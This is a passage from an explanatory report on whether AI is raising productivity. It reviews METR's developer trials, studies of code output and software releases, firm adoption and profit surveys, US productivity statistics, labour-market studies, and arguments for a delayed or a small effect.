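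METR distrusts the data mainly because people who expected a lot from AI stayed out of the study. More programmers than before said they would not do half of their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

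Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. Others had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Some also said the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, so tasks that took the same time may not have produced equally good work.

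METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its estimates are probably too low. It bases this largely on conversations with participants, and calls the trial very weak evidence about the size of the change. A slowdown like the one in 2025 now seems unlikely for most of these programmers, but no reliable figure exists for how much time they save.

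### How missing tasks hide a gain

The withheld tasks could matter a lot. Suppose a programmer's tasks would fill a 40-hour week without AI. She submits 28 hours' worth to the trial and holds back the other 12 because AI would halve the time they take. The trial measures a 4% saving on the submitted tasks, or about 1.1 hours. Adding the 6 hours she saves on the withheld tasks brings her total saving to about 7.1 hours, or 18% of the week, compared with the trial's 4%.

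In general,

true saving = (1 − w)·m + w·g

where w is the withheld share of working time, m is the saving the trial measures, and g is the saving on the withheld tasks. In the example, this gives 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50% = 17.8%. (That this matches METR's result for the returning programmers is a coincidence.) With only 10% of working time withheld, the true saving would be 8.6%.

Nobody knows the values of w and g. METR's "30% to 50%" is the share of programmers who withheld at least some tasks, whether one in fifty or half. METR believes the selection affects only a minority of programmers and tasks, which would limit the error. The estimate of g relies on the programmers' own expectations, which were far too high in 2025. But they could tell roughly which tasks suited AI, so the withheld tasks probably gain more than the others.

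*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's data, reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample, with savings of 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the overall estimate to 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speedup, including the one-hour cut-off, and does not offer the 20% as a best guess.

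The selection effect is a particular problem for a warning system because, as AI becomes more useful, more people and tasks leave a trial of this kind and the trial understates the gain by more. An office that waited for such a trial to show a large effect before taking a capability seriously would be more likely to miss a real danger than to raise a false alarm.

### Speed uplift and value uplift

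A trial with no missing tasks would still measure only speed uplift, not value uplift. To explain the difference, METR (2026) distinguishes "old tasks", which take up a person's time before AI is available, from "new tasks", which the person chooses once they have AI.

In METR's example, an engineer spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. AI then halves the time each pull request takes but doesn't speed up the documents. If the engineer still divides the day equally, they now produce four documents and eight pull requests. The original day's work took eight hours without AI and takes six with it, a speed uplift of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, an uplift of 50%. The value uplift lies between the two. If the value of the engineer's work is the square root of documents times pull requests,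 it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

The range widens when AI speeds up some tasks far more than others. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. For the same engineer using the same tool, speed uplift is then 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, and value uplift is 124%. METR's ordering of these figures assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their tasks accordingly. The 2025 trial casts doubt on whether people know how much AI helps, and METR accepts that the order could reverse in practice.

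The most extreme examples are what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick, like the unimportant dashboard in METR's earlier example. A footnote to METR's survey shows how such tasks can inflate an average. Someone spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI does not speed up the rest of the week at all. The speed uplift on the new tasks is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, although the website may hardly matter.

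That may partly explain why the median gain in METR's survey was 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value. The survey measured value with three different questions. One was how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and another was how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would need as a replacement.

METR suspects that even the value figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have had unusual experiences with AI.

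On one of the value questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Most tasks in the 2025 trial date from February and March of that year, so the first figure can be compared with the trial's results. It is close to what the trial's participants believed and far from what METR measured. The survey covered different people and projects, so its respondents may have gained, but their memories are not good evidence that they did.

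A rough calculation shows how much an error of the same size would matter now. In 2025 the participants believed they were working 1.25 times as fast (1/0.80), but they were working 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19), so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's answers by 1.5 would reduce the threefold gain in speed to about twofold, and the gain in value to between 0.9 and 1.3 times. The error may have changed since 2025, and applying it to value is questionable because it was an error about speed. But a correction of that size would still leave a gain in speed, while it might not leave a gain in value. Informal polls deserve even less weight. According to Infobae, Anthropic staff estimated in October 2026 that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, an estimate METR considered very weak evidence.

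### Comparing one AI system with another

METR has since tried a study design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by two METR researchers, every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for training an AI model. Each was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

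METR sets the task, so participants cannot hold back the work that suits AI best. They also keep access to AI, so they have no reason to refuse on that account. But the pilot covers a single task, and a computer can measure success by timing the program, as in many benchmarks. The result may not carry over to work in which a reviewer's judgment matters. METR also published it as an unpolished note that does not necessarily represent the organization's view. Repeating the comparison with each new system would show how quickly AI's help is improving, but not how much time the first system saved compared with working without AI.

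## How much of a developer's gain reaches the finished product?

Before a programmer's finished change can improve a product, somebody has to review it, test it together with everyone else's changes and release it, and users have to install the new version. The time these steps take limits how much delivery can speed up when programmers code faster.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a new feature takes ten working days from decision to release. The programmer spends three of them coding, and the other seven go on design, review, testing and approval. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the feature takes 8.5 days, so delivery is 10/8.5 or 1.18 times as fast. If AI makes coding instant, the feature still takes seven days, and delivery is 1.43 times as fast. In general,

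delivery speed = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

where s is the share of delivery time that goes on coding and k is how many times faster coding becomes. However large k gets, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − s). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, cite the same ceiling from an economic model of automation.

The formula holds the other seven days constant, but that time may increase because faster programmers send more work to the same reviewers. If each feature then waits an extra day and a half for review, the delay cancels the gain from doubling the coding speed.

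### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the gain remains after each step. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, by combining the site's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used Copilot. They compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task alone and submit the result as a pull request.

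The researchers paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because a partner from the same year might have been using AI privately. They then compared each developer's output with that developer's average before the adoption date. The table shows adopters' extra output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software for users.

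| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* also reports the headline result that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. The 180% is the sum of the three effects on commits, and the 30% is the sum of the two effects on releases. Adding these effects requires a strong assumption, because the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025.

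The averages also give every developer equal weight, so an increase from one commit a week to two counts as much as an increase from 100 to 200. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who write most of the code. Total output therefore probably rose by less than the table suggests. The table's first row is the least informative, since agents tend to write wordier code.

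Developers may also adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if timing explained that whole rise, most of the 109% rise for supervised agents would remain.

The trial at Microsoft, Accenture and a third firm also provides randomized evidence on autocomplete. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) reports its 26% gain with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. That range includes both the 36% for commits and the 11% for pull requests. These studies include no comparable trial of agents.

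To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues modelled each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the human effort spent on it. If the earlier stage produces A times as much while the human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ describes how strongly a stage depends on the material it receives, and σ describes how easily more material can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives ρ = −3. With σ this far below 1, extra code helps little unless people also put more effort into checking and assembling it.

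Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this, the formula predicts 1.55 times as many files and, when applied four more times, 9.1% more releases, close to the measured 10%. With unlimited code, it predicts 9.4%. On this model, a tool that only wrote code could hardly have increased releases more than autocomplete did, however good it became. Supervised agents increased releases by 20%, which the researchers attribute to agents also helping with later stages. They call the model highly stylized, and it has two adjustable numbers to fit five results, so it is better evidence for the general pattern than for the exact limit.

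Developers still have to find users for what they release. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps each month and measured how much people used them in their first three months. Apple's App Store went from between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, a long decline ended at about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and the number has since recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. But total use of each month's new releases stayed roughly flat on the two phone stores and continued to fall for Chrome extensions.

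Demirer and colleagues infer that the additional apps have done little for users. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. But if the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number with at least ten ratings still grew by a third, so some of the additional apps may have served a small audience well. The researchers can't tell whether the others are poor products or users have no more attention to give. Their data also exclude software that companies build for themselves or sell to other companies.

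### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement.

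Some of that rise may not come from AI. To isolate AI's part, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI. They then removed any change seen over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 25, a rise of 25%, while these coworkers' output rises by 10%, perhaps because of pressure from management or a busy season. The estimated effect of AI is then 1.25/1.10 ≈ 1.14, or a 14% rise. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people adopt at different times.

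Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as the developer used it more. At the level of use in April 2026, output was 1.46 times as high under strict controls, which compare developers only within the same calendar month. A second analysis by He and colleagues, which followed the effect month by month, found that output was 1.51 times as high after three months, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine. This analysis controls for the announcement, which had little direct effect, but not for everything else that changed from month to month, so the near-doubling may include growth that would have happened without AI.

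The size of AI's effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. An engineer who adopts AI may decide at the same time to work differently. Heavy use may also result from high output, since people who write more code have more occasions to use AI. When He and colleagues estimated the effect as a single average increase, the result ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the two lowest estimates could have arisen by chance. They consider the evidence strong that AI raised output, but not strong enough to establish by how much.

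They also think their estimates are closer to an upper limit than to an industry average, because the company was an unusually favourable site. The company did not cap spending on AI tools and encouraged people to experiment. Its bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Much of its code was also new. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, compared with 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate is not clearly different from zero. That contrast is consistent with the slowdown METR found in 2025 among people working on mature projects.

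The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level while the number of human reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped largely by letting AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from 39% to 21%.

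If this had let many more faults through, the developers should have had to undo a larger share of their merged changes. That share stayed flat or fell slightly, which is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But it would not reflect faults that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

He and colleagues had no release records, so they could track the gain only up to merged pull requests. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the 65% gain in pull requests from supervised agents shrank to 20% by release. If the company's gain shrank by the same proportion, twice as many pull requests would mean about 30% more releases. That estimate is rough, because a company selling to businesses may release software quite differently from developers with public projects.

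### When the count becomes the target

Pull requests are easy to count, and the count is a reasonable guide to output as long as nobody has a reason to inflate it. Once an employer makes the count a target, engineers have a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, or to put off a difficult repair and finish several easy ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

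He and his colleagues looked for signs of this. Splitting would have made pull requests smaller, but the median one grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. If developers had been responding to the target alone, everyone's output should have jumped soon after the announcement, but it rose as individuals took up AI. The additional work was not mainly routine. At April 2026 levels of AI use, pull requests had grown 2.1 times for new features and 2.6 times for bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times overall.

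These checks make deliberate gaming unlikely, but they don't establish that the extra work was valuable. The number of files per pull request did not grow, so the additional lines may just be wordier code. Some of the bug fixes may repair faults that AI introduced. The researchers could not check this directly, but they found that developers who had merged an AI-written change were no more likely to follow it with a fix than with a new feature. The count of merged pull requests also doesn't reflect the change in reviewing, because it includes each one whether or not a person has read it.

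A much larger study points to gains of a similar size. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, tracked 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025. They compared each engineer's weeks with and without Copilot, which removes lasting differences in skill or role. At equal hours of coding and web browsing, engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light use, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 41% more in weeks of heavy use. The comparison holds hours equal because people who work longer in a week would both use Copilot more and finish more.

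It also means the 41% leaves out any benefit from needing fewer hours. But the engineers weren't assigned to use Copilot in particular weeks. A week of clear, well-defined work might raise both Copilot use and the number of pull requests, even if Copilot contributed nothing. Heilman and colleagues considered a randomized trial impractical because engineers who lost Copilot would probably switch to another AI tool.

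They tested several rival explanations. An engineer's Copilot use hardly predicted how many pull requests teammates completed, which counts against a shared deadline as the cause. An engineer's use of Microsoft's AI in Word, Excel and similar programs did not predict their own output much either. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' work in weeks when they used Copilot heavily, so they were not simply making time to code by reviewing less. According to DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, the effect was strongest for pull requests that touched seven or more files, the opposite of what would happen if engineers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests. All three authors work for Microsoft, but the main reason for caution is that they had to assume there were no unmeasured differences between the weeks they compared.

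### When bottlenecks give way

Teams can remove bottlenecks or work around them, and surveys of software teams by Google's DORA research programme found signs of change between 2024 and 2025. According to TechTarget, the 2024 survey associated a 25% increase in AI adoption with a 1.5% fall in the amount of software teams delivered and a 7.2% fall in release stability. The next survey, which covered nearly 5,000 people according to Salva (2025), in *How are developers using AI?*, linked AI adoption with more delivery. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) adds that instability still rose.

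DORA's result relies on people's reports about their own teams, and teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in other ways. The programme also changed how it measures effects between the two years, so the sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly. The reversal in direction is still informative, particularly together with the differences between teams. Google Cloud (2025) reports gains where the parts of a system can change independently and feedback is fast, and little or no benefit where the parts depend closely on one another and processes are slow.

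At the company in He and colleagues' study, automated review let the extra code through, but pull requests with a written human comment did not move any faster. The slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours before volume surged, 114 hours at the worst point and about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered because fewer changes went through this kind of review. This removes the bottleneck only if the AI reviewers catch what people used to catch. The steady rate of reversals suggests that they do, but can't confirm it.

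AI tools are also starting to handle later steps. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34% in Demirer and colleagues' results, probably because the agents open pull requests on their own. Demirer told Eastwood that AI can relieve many of the remaining bottlenecks, such as approvals, if they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. He also suggests smaller teams and more people for the later stages. These changes wouldn't give app users more time to try new apps.

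Delivery can speed up by a larger factor each time AI removes another bottleneck. In the ten-day example, instant coding cuts delivery to seven days. If three of those seven days go on review and AI makes review instant too, delivery takes four days. Each step saves three days, but the first multiplies delivery speed by 1.43 and the second by a further 1.75. A period in which AI writes far more code but products barely change could therefore end quickly. Slow growth in releases is weak evidence that AI codes badly. It is still some evidence, because part of the reviewing is necessary only when AI's code has faults like those METR's maintainers found.

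Two studies differ on why the gains grow over time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output rose as people used AI more, which suggests that developers need practice and that companies need time to reorganize. Demirer and colleagues credit better AI models. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain was stable for months and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the period studied, showed no such growth.

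Neither study establishes whether the growth comes from practice and reorganization or from better models. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of practice from that of new models, but a fictitious model release they inserted in August 2025 as a check appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues' Claude Code users were gaining experience while the models improved, and autocomplete may take less practice to use well. If practice and reorganization drive the growth, output will trail new capabilities by months, even at companies that spend freely on AI. If better models drive it, a new release could raise output at companies that have changed nothing else.

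## Why have company and national statistics moved so little?

Output at a software company studied by He and colleagues was still rising after ten months, and most firms have barely started using AI by comparison. In spring 2026, only about a fifth of American firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, so national statistics mostly cover businesses that AI has had little chance to change. But low adoption can't be the whole explanation, because most managers at firms that use AI also report no effect on profit.

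### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a national sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% had used it in at least one business function, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 19.8% for early May, and TechInformed, summarizing a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reports just over 21% for the second quarter. The share rose about three percentage points in half a year.

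Older figures from the same survey are much lower, partly because the question was narrower. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple office tasks such as drafting emails. The share on that wording was around 9% in mid-2025, judging by the Federal Reserve (2026). Joining the two series would make adoption appear to double within months, so Poleg plots them with a visible break.

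The headline share also gives a firm with three employees the same weight as one with 30,000. Weighting by employment raises it from 18% to 32%. In the spring, AI was used by 37% of firms with at least 250 employees, 39.7% of firms in the information sector, and about 14% of retailers. The question doesn't measure how much a firm uses AI, so a single use in two weeks counts as a yes. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most commonly sales.

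These numbers limit how large a national effect could be. Suppose every firm that uses AI became 5% more productive. If those firms employ 32% of workers and are otherwise typical, national productivity would rise by 0.32 × 5%, or 1.6%, over the years it took the firms to make that gain.

### What firms report about profit

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, from 97 countries according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among those at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organization was scaling AI agents, meaning that it had moved past trials, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%.

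The share of respondents who said AI had added to their organization's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a common measure of profit) did not rise. It was 37%, compared with the 39% that IT Brief Australia reported for 2025. With a sample of this size, chance alone could move the result by more than two points, so the difference is not evidence of a real change.

A yes-or-no question can miss growth, since a firm whose profit from AI triples still gives the same answer. McKinsey also counts "high performers", respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of EBIT and describe its value as significant. Their share of respondents stayed at about 6%, so few firms can have moved from a small effect to a large one. All of these answers are still opinions, since most firms have no good way to calculate AI's effect on profit.

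Savings in one department can also disappear before they reach total profit. About four in ten respondents whose organizations use AI in supply chain management said it had cut costs there. But AI itself costs money, and a fifth of respondents said their organization had limited its use because of operating costs. Competition may also force a firm to pass its savings on to customers, so AI can do useful work without changing profit.

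Of respondents who use AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial also believed AI had made them more productive, even though they worked more slowly with it, so such self-reports are weak evidence of a gain. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but they have an obvious reason to do so whether or not AI has helped.

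Nearly three quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done around AI, compared with a quarter of other firms. This could support the delay explanation, because if redesign produces the profit and is slow, most firms have yet to see theirs. However, there were only 92 high performers, and well-run firms may be better at both redesigning work and making money.

### The report that 95% of organizations got nothing

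*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab, is much more pessimistic. It states that 95% of organizations were getting zero return from generative AI. In the first half of 2025, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. None of these samples was random, and people who attend a conference may be unusually enthusiastic about AI or unusually frustrated with it.

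The 95% refers to AI systems that a firm builds or buys for a specific task. According to the report, 60% of organizations had evaluated such a system, 20% had run a pilot (a small-scale trial), and 5% had put one into use successfully. A system counted as successful if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit.

The 95% includes the 80% of organizations that never ran a pilot. Of the 20% that did, one in four succeeded, or 5% of all organizations. According to the report, about 40% of organizations successfully implemented general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

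The sample is also small. Five percent of the 52 organizations interviewed would be two or three. The organizations weren't randomly chosen, but even if they had been and three had succeeded, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 1% and 16%.

The 95% also includes organizations that did not measure a return, though they may have had one. The study measured returns six months after a pilot, which is early, given how long the gains took at He and colleagues' company. It also found that workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed used personal AI accounts for their work, while only 40% of companies had bought a subscription. Any time those workers saved would not be counted in the returns from official projects.

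The report also can't establish why projects failed. It attributes the failures to systems that don't retain feedback or adapt to a firm's way of working, and it recommends agents that do. Project NANDA develops infrastructure for such agents, so it has an interest in that diagnosis. The report's 5% is close to McKinsey's 6%, probably because both figures count only large effects. When McKinsey asks about any effect at all, the share is six times as high.

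### American productivity has risen, but probably not because of AI

National productivity has moved. Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and growth over the full year was 2.1%, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts growth at 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Compounded over almost seven years, the difference puts output per hour nearly 5% above the old trend.

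Later revisions often change these numbers by more than any plausible effect of AI. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate for the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%. Earlier in the year it had lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing output. Together with a further gain in the last quarter of 2025, that raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. The 3.6% may rise too, because the Commerce Department has since revised third-quarter economic growth from 3.4% to 4.3% (RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026)).

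To find the causes, economists break growth in output per hour into parts:

growth in output per hour = more capital per hour + better-qualified workers + fuller use of capital and labour + remainder

The remainder is called utilization-adjusted total factor productivity. If AI helped the same people produce more with the same equipment, the gain should appear there. A data centre counts as capital, so building one can raise output per hour through the first term even if AI doesn't improve anyone's work.

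In the four quarters to March 2026, output per hour rose by 2.5%, but the adjusted measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco rose by only 0.07%. The comparison is from Philip Luck at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, as summarized in 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026). Luck attributes the pickup to labour hoarding. He argues that firms kept more staff than they needed during the pandemic and later produced more without hiring, so output per hour rose with no change in technology. His measure of hoarding predicted which industries became more productive, but none of six measures of exposure to AI did so to a statistically significant degree.

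International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the gain to higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. Luck found instead that capital had been growing more slowly than before, but neither account attributes the gain mainly to AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the pickup probably reflects factors that were present before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far.

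The research firm Gavekal gives AI more credit. According to Exame's *Crescimento artificial* (2026), Gavekal found that productivity rose in 13 of the 14 quarters to mid-2026, with much of the gain in services, where AI should help most. This is fairly weak evidence of an AI effect, since services make up most of the economy and Luck's comparison of individual industries found no such pattern.

Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, or roughly a tenth of the nearly 5% gained on the old trend. In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov sees no AI miracle and calculates that total factor productivity fell in 2026. The data can't settle which of them is right, because a contribution as small as Furman's estimate couldn't be distinguished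 from data revisions, and Luck's six insignificant results don't rule it out.

### Jobs and pay

Employment records from payrolls and tax offices offer another way to look for an effect, without relying on managers' opinions. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, a large American payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. The comparison accounts for shocks that affect a whole firm, but it is harder to rule out causes that affect junior staff in particular, such as firms having hired too many young programmers during the pandemic.

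In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the records showed no effect on pay or hours, and the estimates ruled out average changes of more than 1%. This doesn't strictly contradict the American payroll study, because the young people missing from those payrolls are mostly people firms never hired, and they are too small a share of the workforce to change an average much.

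Carollo and colleagues say AI has so far had small and somewhat mixed effects on the American labour market. Furman sees signs of disruption among young workers and in certain industries. Mihov thinks firms that attribute layoffs to AI are mostly correcting earlier overhiring.

Managers have expected AI to have larger effects than it did. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% thought AI would shrink their organization's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, yet 39% expected cuts in the year ahead. Managers are much better at predicting whether they will use AI. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of firms in the Census survey expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were. The effects of AI seem to take longer than firms expect, or turn out smaller.

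### The argument for a delay

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". *Position* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes the same gap between what AI can do and what organizations gain from it. American productivity growth sped up about eight years after Solow's remark and stayed high for roughly a decade. Many economists credit computers with much of that rise.

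Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) uses the electrification of factories to explain why such a delay can happen. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Machines had to stand close to the shafts, so factories were built tall and compact. The first owners to electrify often replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but did not change how the work was done.

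The larger gains from electricity came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and few owners would scrap an old one that still made money. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first commercial power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They reached half about 20 years later, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

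*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) adds that statistics may show a loss before a gain. To use a major new technology, firms have to invest in training, reorganization and new ways of working. National accounts count software and research as investment, but for most of this other work they record the wages of the people doing it but not what they produce.

In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers each produce one unit a year. For two years, 10 of them stop their normal work to build new processes around AI. They then return to production, and if the processes work, each of the 100 workers produces 15% more than before.

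| | Units produced | Processes built (uncounted, valued at the output given up) | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 a year | 10 a year | 0.90 |
| Year 3, if the processes work | 115 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Year 3, if they fail | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, although everyone is working as hard as before. It then jumps by 28% in year 3 (115/90), almost twice the true improvement, because 10 of the 25 additional units come from people returning to their old jobs. The firm loses 20 units before year 3 and makes them up four months into year 4.

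In the first two years, the successful firm and the failing one have identical figures, so a dip in productivity is not evidence that a gain will follow.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level once they counted the unrecorded investment that went with computer hardware and software. They inferred the size of that investment from the stock market, reasoning that investors pay more for a firm than its recorded assets are worth when it also has valuable unrecorded ones. This method would be risky for AI today, because high share prices may reflect the same optimism about AI that the estimate is meant to check.

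National figures show no obvious dip from AI. If firms employing a fifth of all workers did what the firm in the example does, measured national productivity would fall by 2%, about a year's normal growth. American productivity has instead grown faster than before 2020. Either few firms are investing on that scale, or something else is hiding the dip. Furman's description fits the first explanation. He thinks most firms have not used AI at scale, some have lost productivity because they hired people to work out how to use it, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained a lot.

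David's example also has a selection effect. Historians study the long delays with electric motors and computers because both eventually raised productivity, and they rarely write about technologies that never did. But a firm can install new software far faster than it can build a factory, so the delay for AI could be much shorter than 40 years.

### The argument for a small effect

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects little even after the delay is over. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Delo's *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva* summarizes his warning that savings on single tasks don't carry over directly to a whole economy. What counts is how much of the economy's work those tasks make up:

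productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

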